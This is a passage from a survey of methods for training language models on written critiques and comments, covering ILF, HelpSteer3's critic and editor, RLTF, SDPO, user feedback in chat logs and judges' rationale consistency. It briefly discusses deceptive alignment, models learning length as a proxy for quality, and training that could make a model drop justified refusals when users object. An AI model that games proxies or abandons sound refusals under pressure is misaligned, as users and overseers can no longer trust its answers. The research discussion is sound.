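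Comparisons had a larger effect than critiques. When a reward model trained on the 5,000 comparisons picked the best of 64 FeedME summaries, its picks won 45.1% of the time, though this required generating 64 summaries for every one used. When the reward model chose among 64 summaries from the ILF model, the win rate rose to 50.8%, about level with people. Scheurer and colleagues infer that critiques and comparisons supply different information, but they did not have the reward model choose among summaries from the model trained on human summaries. Without that control, some of the 5.7-point gain could come from training GPT-3 on decent summaries of any kind.

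The 2022 experiment's win rate of 51% from only 100 critiques looked more impressive, but it was measured on just 100 test posts and against weaker summaries. Reddit users had written those summaries of their own posts, and people preferred the new human summaries to them 72% of the time. In 2023, training on 100 refinements gave a win rate of 19.6%, no better than training on 100 original summaries and worse than using FeedME directly. The researchers wrote the 2022 critiques themselves and said how to improve the summary, while the raters in 2023 could write whatever they liked.

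Repeating the five steps gave mixed results. Scheurer and colleagues compared three rounds of 100 refinements with a single round of 300. When they kept training the same model from round to round, the two approaches tied. A fresh model trained on all three rounds at once won 55.6% of the time. They suspect that the continuously trained model forgot what it had learned earlier.

### How much of the improvement comes from the critique

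A model may improve a summary simply because someone asks it to try again. To check for this before any training, Scheurer and colleagues had FeedME refine summaries with and without the critique. People then judged whether each new summary was better than the original and whether it addressed the most important point in the critique.

| New summary | Beats the original | Fixes the point raised |
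|---|---|---|
| Refinement without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with the critique, picked at random from five | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Human summary | 83.2% | 74.0% |

A new summary no better than the original would win 50% of the time. Asking for an improvement raises the win rate by 9.4 points, the critique adds another 4.5, and selection adds another 5.2. About half of the total gain therefore required nothing from the rater, and the critique's contribution is only about twice the standard error of each figure.

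The critique has a much larger effect in the second column, where it raises the share of refinements that address the rater's point by 18.8 percentage points. The critique therefore affected what changed more than it improved the summary overall. One possible reason is the 48-token limit, since adding a missing fact may mean dropping something else readers wanted.

Selection also depends on the critique, because each new summary is scored on whether it incorporates the critique. But Scheurer and colleagues did not test the best of five refinements written without a critique, so part of the last step's gain may come from having five to choose from. The scoring was also fairly weak. Its choices beat random ones 56% of the time, whereas taking the longest of the five refinements beat random choice 65% of the time. Length may be a valid signal here, because raters often wanted a longer summary.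 In 77% of cases their complaint was about coverage, usually that something important was missing, and the original summaries averaged 29 tokens, compared with 41 for the human-written ones. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned to include important facts or to write more.

The person who wrote the ideal summary had also written the critique, so the human summaries are not a fair benchmark for the second column. The 2022 study found a wider gap between refinements with and without critiques. Of the refinements written with the critique and then selected, 72% took up at least one of its points, compared with 15% of those written without it. Critiques that say what to do are probably easier to follow, and a model would produce few of their specific suggestions by chance.

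### What is left when the critique is gone

In the Minecraft example, ILF would train a model to produce the corrected description from the story and the question. The training example doesn't mark "in the video game Minecraft" as the correction, or include the standard behind it, that a description of a setting should say what sort of world it is.

Some of the emphasis does survive, because the training penalty is largest for words the model did not expect. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of about 0.1, while a word to which it gave 0.05 has a penalty of about 3. Training therefore concentrates on the places where the refinement differs from what the model would have written. Many of those are the rater's corrections, but others are changes that the refining model made for no stated reason, and the penalty does not distinguish between them.

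The trained model can learn what many refinements have in common. If three quarters of the critiques ask for missing information, it can learn to include more. A reason that appears in only a few critiques has little effect. Training also leaves out the critique's explanation of why the information belonged in the summary, so the model has the same credit assignment problem as a reward model trained on bare comparisons. If refinements are both longer and more complete, for example, the training data doesn't show which of the two made them better. ILF also drops the original summary, so the loss contains no direct contrast between the flawed version and the corrected one.

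The figures for how often a summary fixes the fault the rater pointed out describe the training data. For the trained model's own summaries, Scheurer and colleagues measured only people's preferences. They do not report whether those summaries avoid the faults that raters had criticized, which would have been a modest version of the transfer test.

In one experiment, Scheurer and colleagues tried to keep the reason by training GPT-3 to read a post and an original summary, write the critique, and then write the refinement. Its summaries won 26.1% of the time, 10 points less than those of the model trained on refinements alone. Scheurer and colleagues think that writing both was too hard for the model, or that the dataset or training settings were inadequate. Shi and colleagues found similar losses when models had to write a rationale before a label. At test time, GPT-3 had to rely on critiques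 it had written itself, and a bad one could spoil the refinement that followed, so the result doesn't show that the critiques were useless.

### Critiques of programs that fail

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to 974 short Python exercises, each with three automatic tests. CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, generated 30 programs for each exercise. For 321 exercises, none of the 30 passed the tests. For each of these, raters picked a failed program that looked easy to repair, wrote a critique, and made the smallest edit that would get the program to pass. The researchers kept 195 sets of program, critique and edit.

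In one exercise, the program had to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. It sorted the list and added the first three numbers. The rater explained that this gives the sum of the three smallest numbers of any kind, and that the code must ignore zero and negative numbers. The program needed one extra line to do this.

A model this small is bad at following critiques, so Chen and colleagues first trained a copy to make repairs, using 44 of the raters' edits. The share of its attempts that worked rose from 2% to 19%. Given the critiques for 128 other exercises, this copy produced at least one working repair for 78 of them. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono on those 78 programs, with only the exercise as input. The table compares its results on 100 new exercises with those of copies trained on other solutions to the same 78 exercises.

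| Training data | Solved on the first try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs by the model, from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

The 3-point lead over human repairs is small for a test of 100 exercises. The poor result for the dataset's own solutions is more informative, because those programs are correct too. Chen and colleagues found that CodeGen-Mono assigned low probability to more of them, which may make them harder to learn from than repaired versions of the model's own code. Some of ILF's advantage may come from the style of its training data, and the critique is a way to get correct answers in that style.

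The content of the critiques was important for these programming exercises. The model had already failed each one 30 times, so trying again was unlikely to help. When Chen and colleagues gave the untrained model critiques written for other programs, its chance of finding a working repair within ten tries fell from 13.8% to 4%. The content of a critique seems to matter most where a model cannot find the improvement alone, and a model could often do so when summarizing Reddit posts.

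It is less clear what the final model learned from 78 programs. Few new exercises would require ignoring negative numbers, but some faults recur across exercises. In a sample of 50 human critiques, 36% dealt with formatting and 30% with logic. A model could learn to return results in the requested format, a habit that could carry over to many exercises, without learning anything like the rater's reason for it.

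### HelpSteer3's critic and editor

ILF uses each critique once, to produce training data. Wang and colleagues used the critiques and edits in HelpSteer3 to train two models that run whenever someone asks a question. After another model drafts an answer, a feedback model writes critiques of the draft, and an edit model rewrites it using those critiques. People can therefore read the critiques that led to the final answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that users could choose which critiques to apply, but they did not test this.

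Both models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The feedback model learned to imitate raters' critiques. The edit model took the prompt, the draft and the critiques the human editor had applied, and learned to reproduce the editor's edits.

At first, the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the critiques identified clear faults. Human editors keep most of a draft, so a model can predict most words of an edit correctly by copying. To correct this, Wang and colleagues used 3,274 answers for which they had both an edit that followed the critiques and an early edit that did not. They trained a reward model to prefer the first edit to both the second and an unchanged draft, then used it in reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying. These comparisons differ from ordinary ones because the preferred edit is the one that responds to the stated reasons.

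The next table shows results for drafts by another model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, on two automatic benchmarks. "Prompted" means the drafting model did the job itself from instructions, without special training for it.

| Critic | Editor | Arena Hard (difficult prompts) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (easy prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Trained | Trained | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| Trained | Trained, without reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 64.4 |
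| None | Trained, without reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Trained | Prompted | 85.4 | 66.2 |
| Prompted | Prompted | 84.6 | 64.6 |

The third and fourth rows show the effect of the critique, because those two editors trained on the same edits, one with critiques and one without. On difficult prompts, the editor with critiques scored 1.9 points higher, and the one without them did slightly worse than the unedited draft. On easy prompts, the editor with critiques scored 3 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that an editor needs specific criticism only when the task is hard. This agrees with the contrast between Reddit summaries and failed programs, but the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about plus or minus 1.5 points, so that benchmark alone is weak evidence.

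Many of the feedback model's critiques described an answer without suggesting any change. To find more useful ones, Wang and colleagues generated up to 64 per answer and ranked them by how often they used words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". With eight drafts per prompt and 16 useful critiques for each, the system scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Choosing the best of 16 drafts with no critiques or edits took a similar amount of computing and gave 88.5. A better model for picking the final answer raised the full system's score to 92.7, the highest on that benchmark in March 2025.

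In-house raters were less decisive when they compared the full system's answers with plain drafts on 44 usable prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, preferred the draft on 7, and rated the two about the same on the other 21. If neither were better, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also applied ILF's last step, training models only on the system's final answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. Most of that gain may have little to do with critiques, because Nemotron wrote the drafts and already scored 85.0 itself. Training Nemotron on the final answers raised its score to 88.4. That 3.4-point gain is a fairer estimate of how much critiques, edits and selection together can improve a model trained on the final answers, though it doesn't separate the three.

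### Human and machine critics

Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace paid raters as the source of critiques. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, write both the critiques and the repairs, then trained CodeGen-Mono on the repairs. CodeGen-Mono solved 19% of new exercises on the first try when InstructGPT had seen one example of the task, and 25% when it had seen two. Both figures are below the 26% that CodeGen-Mono solved without this extra training.

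InstructGPT's critiques were clearly worse than people's. They addressed an average of 1.1 bugs, compared with 1.8 for people's, and 14% identified nothing to fix in a program that had failed its tests. But InstructGPT's repairs often worked even when its critiques were wrong, so the style of its code may have contributed as much to the poor final result as its critiques did. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and machine critiques to narrow as models improved.

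Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human-written critiques of summaries. Raters found its critiques helpful less often than those written by people. Rewrites based on the model's critiques beat rewrites made without them only in large models, and only when the model first generated several critiques and picked the one it scored as most helpful. Using the same computing power to generate several rewrites without critiques and keep the best may have worked just as well or better.

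The model's critiques were more useful to people. Raters who saw them found about 50% more flaws in summaries than raters who worked alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had hidden on purpose, and raters found it 45% of the time with help, compared with 27% without. The help did not make raters much less careful, since the people who wrote those summaries accepted 71% of the assisted critiques as valid and 73% of the others. However, assisted raters took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15% of those. A dataset collected this way would contain better criticism, but people would have approved many of the reasons in it rather than thought of them.

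By 2025, the difference between critics had become hard to detect in at least one setting. In the last two rows of the HelpSteer3 table, the editor is the same and only the critic changes. The critic trained on human critiques leads by 0.8 points on Arena Hard, which is within the margin of error, and by 1.6 on AlpacaEval. The prompted critic leads on MT Bench, 9.11 to 8.94. It wrote critiques four to five times as long and often asked for more detail, so the answers grew longer too. Human critiques may have helped mainly when the editor was trained to use them, since that combination had the best score on difficult prompts. Both critics were Llama 3 models, and current models would probably write better critiques without special training.

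A model's critique may be fluent and accurate but still omit some of what lowers the answer's score. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could write a critique naming the flaw. Their results suggest that the models detected problems their critiques did not mention, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

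## Can reinforcement learning use comments in place of scores?

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms accept only a number for each attempt, so a comment must be converted into a score before they can use it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give two comments that could both be scored 0.8: "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos". The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. It is also unclear what score to give a comment like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?"

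A single score also doesn't identify which part of an answer was wrong. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, generates several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's own score. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If one of four programs passes its tests and scores 1 while the others score 0, its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. That −0.25 applies equally to every token of a failed program, including tokens in correct lines. If all four programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

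### Learning to do without the comment

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that receive comments during training but not when people use them. In training, a model answers a prompt, receives a score and a comment, and answers again with the comment in view. The test counts only the first answer, because users want a good answer the first time.

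The obvious approach, rewarding both the first answer and the one given after a comment, improved first answers on most tasks no more than ordinary training without comments did. The model can earn its reward by using comments when it has them, and nothing in the objective makes a comment affect the first answer. Song and colleagues therefore tested two additions.

The first, RLTF-SD, is a form of self-distillation, in which a model that has read the comment teaches the same model without it:

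1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each receives a score.
2. A critic comments on each answer.
3. The model reads the prompt, its answer and the comment, and writes a second answer, which also receives a score.
4. The advantage of each second answer is its score minus the average score of the first answers.
5. Training raises or lowers the probability of the second answer given the prompt alone, in proportion to that advantage. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers continues alongside.

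Step 4 subtracts the average score of the first answers, whereas standard practice would subtract the average score of the second answers. Suppose one of four first answers is right, and the comments lead to four correct second answers. Subtracting the second average gives all four an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from its corrections. Subtracting the first average gives each an advantage of 0.75. Advantages of zero would be common under the standard method when comments work well. If 95% of second answers are correct, all the answers in a group of eight will be correct about 66% of the time.

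Step 5 introduces a bias, because the second answers come from a model that has seen the comment. The standard correction weights each answer by its probability without the comment divided by its probability with it. This ratio multiplies across tokens, so small differences compound. A ratio of 0.9 on each of 100 tokens gives a weight of about 0.00003, and 1.1 gives about 14,000. Song and colleagues found that these weights made training unstable even when capped, so they left the weights out and accepted the bias. ILF is close to a special case of their method, a version that learns from successful second answers and ignores failed ones, which did worse in their tests.

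The second addition, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the comment:

penalty = −λ × log P(comment, given the prompt and the first answer)

Here λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the rewards. The formula resembles the rationale term that Just and colleagues added to DPO, but their model was told which answer had won before it predicted the rationale. Here the model sees only the prompt and the answer, so it has to work out what is wrong to predict the criticism well. Failed answers also become useful, because each one can receive a comment. In an idealized analysis, Song and colleagues show that a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to estimate how to improve if it has only rewards to learn from. After training, the model can also criticize and revise its own answers, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

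### Puzzles, mathematics and stories

A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, rather than a person, wrote all the comments in these experiments. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about one-thirtieth the size. The table shows the quality of first answers. In Knights and Knaves, the model must work out which speakers always tell the truth and which always lie. The mathematics results come from models trained on the DAPO problem set. Language models scored the creative writing.

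| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, both answers | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
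| LitBench (stories, 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on two of the puzzles. On Binary Matrix, rewarding both answers was almost enough. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, and a 3-point gain on AIME24 is about one of its 30 problems. Song and colleagues suggest that comments help most when the test resembles the training tasks.

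RLTF-SD did clearly worse when each comment was replaced with a sentence stating only that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, so the learner was using more than the verdict. It may have been using the critic's greater skill at puzzles. A comment that identifies a false step in a logic puzzle conveys part of the solution, and the solution doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. The stories are closer to what raters judge, but the standards for them also came from language models.

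### Scoring each token in hindsight

RLTF-SD has to generate a second answer for each comment. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid this with a method called SDPO, in which the model rereads its first answer after seeing the comment. In their example, the prompt asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at "n + 1", which in Python includes n, and the comment is "Don't include n." With the comment in view, the model would no longer write "+ 1" there, but it would keep most of the rest. Each token's advantage is

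advantage = log(probability with the comment / probability without it)

Suppose the probability of "+" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the comment is added to the context. Its advantage is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A token whose probability stays at 0.99 has an advantage of zero. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. SDPO also calculates advantages for the most likely alternatives at each position, so training can raise the probability of a better continuation that the model did not write.

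In the main experiment, a program produced the comments, which were error messages and results of failed tests. On 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the advantages over each answer, which keeps the comment's overall effect but discards information about where the fault was. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the extra information in the comments and knowing where the fault was helped.

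The comments produced only part of the gain. When the model failed a problem it had solved in another attempt, SDPO also showed it the successful program. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with the model's own successful programs alone, and 48.3% with both. The method also depends on how well the model can use comments. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

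The form of the comment also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained models on feedback from a fixed critic model. Training with critiques that followed the solver's reasoning step by step scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than training with a correct reference solution. A reference solution is usually worded differently throughout, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps. A critique of one step mostly affects the tokens where the reasoning failed. Zaidan and colleagues wanted this kind of credit assignment from highlighted phrases in 2007.

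Other 2026 projects get their comments from different sources. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses a judge that supplies both comments and rewards, and trains a model on answers written before and after the comments. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses comments from GPT-4o in its version of SDPO. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) extends self-distillation to agents and shows the teacher what happened after each action.

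### Putting the comment before the answer

Luo and colleagues use what they call a feedback-conditional policy. They place the comment before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. A bad answer is therefore as usable as a good one, because it is paired with an unfavourable comment. To get a good answer from the trained model, they place a favourable comment before the prompt, such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion", and the model writes an answer to match. The evidence here is that the answer received a particular comment, whereas in Scheurer and colleagues' Bayesian reading of ILF it was that the answer is good. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks training methods by how much they compress comments. It places this approach among those that preserve the most, at the opposite end from methods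 that reduce a judgment to one number.

A second stage corrects what the model has learned about which answers earn praise. The model answers new prompts, each preceded by a favourable comment. A critic then comments on the answers, and the model trains on the answers paired with those comments. If an answer written to match praise receives criticism, it becomes a training example of what that criticism describes.

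GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments and also scored each answer. Luo and colleagues used the scores to train a separate model with GRPO, so the experiment directly tests whether text is more useful than a score from the same source. On five mathematics benchmarks, training on comments took Qwen2.5-7B from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second, about the same as the 38.4% reached with GRPO. Training on comments still required scores, which Luo and colleagues used to decide which comments were favourable. They also used correctness to select one right and one wrong answer per prompt for the first stage.

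Unlike scores, the comments did let the model learn which words go with which properties of an answer. When given a favourable comment, it solved 68.5% of the problems in MATH500. When given "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused. Unclear and disorganized", it solved 17.1%. When the comment mentioned "superfluous code", 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the favourable comment.

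A model can know what a word refers to without knowing when the property matters. When favourable comments praised conciseness, answers became shorter each round and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. Conciseness is a good example of a pro tanto reason, since a short solution is better only if it leaves out nothing important, and the training had no way to indicate that limit.

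Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano write comments in the style of an ordinary user. Accuracy was 32.8% with these comments, compared with 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. The researchers conclude that cheap user feedback could be practical. But the same model wrote the casual comment and the careful review in a single response, so its imitation users were probably vaguer than real ones but wrong less often.

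### When text speeds up learning

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* that learning from comments can be exponentially faster than learning from rewards. Their learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives text, but never sees the reward. In one example, the learner must find a hidden solution with L steps, each with S possible versions. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the difficulty grows for four kinds of feedback. Difficulty here is roughly the largest number of actions a learner can try in a row such that each action's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on the earlier ones.

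| Feedback | Growth in difficulty | With 10 versions of each of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right (the reward) | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 |

With only the reward, a learner has to try whole solutions until one works. If a comment shows where the first mistake is, the learner can fix the first step in at most ten tries, keep it, and go on to the second. Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments can distinguish every pair of hypotheses that rewards would distinguish. Comments that are random text don't help the learner.

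These results depend on three conditions. The learner must be able to determine how good each action would be if a given hypothesis about the task were true. It must also be able to identify which hypotheses conflict with a comment. The comments must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits them at least as well as any other. People's reasons may violate the third condition, as with the rater who is drawn to colour but always gives "size" as the reason.

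The exponential gap also comes from a task in which many steps must all be right, so it can't be used to estimate the benefit of a comment on the tone of a letter. The proof concerns a learner that eliminates hypotheses, whereas training a network changes its weights. Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm by prompting a language model to play Battleship and Minesweeper, without training it.

### Remarks in ordinary conversations

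A critic model's comments can contain people's reasons only to the extent that the model learned them from people earlier. Chatbot users are a more direct source, since they often react to an answer in their next message without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One author read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange, set aside those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 reactions in 77 of the remaining 223.

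| Reaction | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives information about it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without explaining | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Approves or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained a reaction, but only 18 of the 101 reactions were in the category closest to a critique. A rephrased request can also show what was missing, but the model has to infer this by comparing the two versions.

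Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Mixtral, an open language model, find and classify such reactions automatically. It marked 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations. Of these, 58 (43%) were correct, and they made up 58% of the passages it should have found. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, after a model had described itself in general terms, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral classified this as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question. Across the whole collection, the method extracted 173,859 reactions from 115,312 conversations, with about 15 negative reactions for every positive one.

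For the first training experiment, they used only answers that had received approval, 8,448 in all. A person who compared the trained models with the originals preferred the trained ones in 69% of cases for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 81.5% for one with 2.8 billion, and 77% for one with 7 billion. These large margins are misleading, because the originals had no training in conversation. When the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it did nearly as well:

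| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Wins according to Eurus | Wins according to FsfairX | Wins according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Answers that users approved of | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| The same, then answers that users rejected | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Eurus and FsfairX are reward models. Selecting for approval added 3 to 6 points on these three measures, and using the rejected answers added another 1 to 4. The last row used KTO, a method that learns from separate answers marked good or bad, without needing pairs. Training therefore used a user's explanation of an error only as the label "bad", so these gains show the value of people's verdicts rather than their reasons.

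Later work is less encouraging about how much feedback conversations contain. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), whose subtitle calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal", points out that the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M had come to evaluate models. WildChat is closer to normal use because its conversations come from people who used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that about 82% expressed no feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Some complaints were unjustified, as when users objected when a model correctly refused a sensitive request.

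Despite this noise, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that training on users' conversations, including their spontaneous feedback, improved models on reasoning and other tasks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies SDPO to real follow-up messages, so the user's words affect training without first being converted into a verdict. This also reduces the need to filter out neutral messages. If a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4, the second message barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the advantages stay close to zero.

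Unjustified complaints are harder to handle, because they do concern the answer. When a user complains about a justified refusal, the effect depends on whether the model still gives the refusal a high probability after reading the complaint. If the model tends to give in when users object, SDPO will train it to comply with such requests at the outset, without any objection.

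## Do models that agree with people's choices also share their reasons?

A judge model writes out its reasons before its verdict, so researchers can check whether those reasons match the ones raters gave. Two groups at Alibaba did this in 2026 with the rationales and critiques in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, Binghai Wang and colleagues in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Both groups found that judge models often pick the same answer as raters while giving different reasons, and both then rewarded judge models for giving the raters' reasons.

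Reward models were writing critiques before anyone compared those critiques with people's. In 2024, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* introduced a reward model that writes a critique of an answer and then uses it to score the answer. It was more accurate on RewardBench than reward models that only score, by 4.65 points for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. Writing a critique first therefore helped the model agree with the recorded choices, but the gain doesn't show whether the critiques named the faults that people had noticed.

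### Splitting reasons and matching them

Free-form rationales are hard to compare because a rater may put several points into one sentence or repeat the same point. Binghai Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split such rationales into atomic reasons, each making a single point. They took 1,000 items from HelpSteer3, 250 each from general conversation, programming, science and languages other than English. For each item, GPT-5 read the comments of all three raters and produced one checklist of three to seven reasons, averaging 4.4.

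GPT-5 had instructions to keep only specific faults that the comments supported, and it dropped praise, vague remarks and points on which the comments conflicted. For example, in an item about whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotized her ministers, it dropped the remark that one answer had named the right minister, because another comment criticized how that answer handled the name. The researchers read 93 checklists and found them faithful to the original comments. Even so, a checklist combines three people's complaints and doesn't record why any one of them chose as they did.

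The judge model lists its five main reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the judge's list with the checklist and scores each human reason from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if the judge makes the same point with the same evidence, and 0 if the judge misses it, contradicts it or mentions it only vaguely. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, which prevents a broad statement such as "it ignores the instructions" from earning credit several times. Rationale consistency is then

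rationale consistency = average over all items of (total match score / number of human reasons)

In one item, a user asks for powerful advertisements for "Tips", with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". The first answer has four slogans with hashtags. The second has three options, labelled in a heading as fewer than 100 characters. Raters preferred the second, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

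| Raters' reasons | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer never names the product. | Found | Missed |
| The first answer uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement. | Missed | Missed |
| The first answer exceeds 100 characters. | Found | Missed |
| The second answer leaves out the idea of playing in advance. | Found | Missed |
| Rationale consistency | 3/4 | 0/4 |

o3-mini favoured the second answer for its emoji, its clear labels and the heading about the character limit. It didn't check whether the first answer kept to the limit. The first slogan has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, so the raters' third reason also assumes that hashtags count.

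The fourth reason is a fault in the answer that raters preferred, so it can't be a reason for their choice, but a judge still earns credit for finding it. o3 wrote that the second answer omits the wording about playing in advance but does better on the product name and the length. It counted the omission against that answer but gave more weight to the other two points.

### How much the models recovered

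Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best reached a rationale consistency of about 0.4. Models with similar outcome accuracy could differ widely in rationale consistency. For example, o3-mini picked the raters' preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro, despite similar outcome accuracy.

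The researchers call reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In most AI safety research, that term refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Nothing in these experiments suggests pretence. o3-mini gave its poor reasons openly, though anyone who saw only the verdict would have missed them. *R-Align* (2026) calls the same problem "spurious correctness", a more neutral term.

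It is hard to say how low 0.4 is, because the researchers don't report how well a person would score. One rater would probably miss some points on a checklist drawn from three people's comments. A judge can also give only five reasons, so it can match at most five of the seven points on the longest checklists, or 71%. And it gets no credit for finding a real fault that no rater mentioned.

The measure is stable. Two different matching models gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.98). The researchers also built a second test set of 207 pairs of creative-writing answers, with comments from a different group of raters, and the judges ranked in much the same order on both sets (rank correlation 0.85). These checks support the comparison between judges, but they don't test whether a judge based its choices on the reasons it listed.

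### Rewarding the raters' reasons

Judge models are usually trained by letting them write reasons and a verdict, then rewarding them when the verdict matches the raters'. Binghai Wang and colleagues added a reward for the reasons, using checklists of human reasons made from all of HelpSteer3. This reward uses average precision, a measure from research on search engines. A program goes down the judge's list of reasons and, at each one that matches the checklist, calculates the share of reasons so far that have matched. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons.

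Suppose raters gave four reasons and the judge recovers two of them:

| Positions of the matching reasons | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 | 0.42 |
| 4 and 5 | (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 | 0.16 |

Both lists contain half of the raters' reasons, but the first scores more than twice as high because it puts them near the top. The program then multiplies this score by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. When two judgments both have the right verdict, the one with better reasons gets a higher reward, whereas a reward based only on verdicts would be the same for both. A right verdict without any matching reason gets a reward of zero.

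The next table shows rationale consistency before training and after each kind of training.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Reward for the verdict | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

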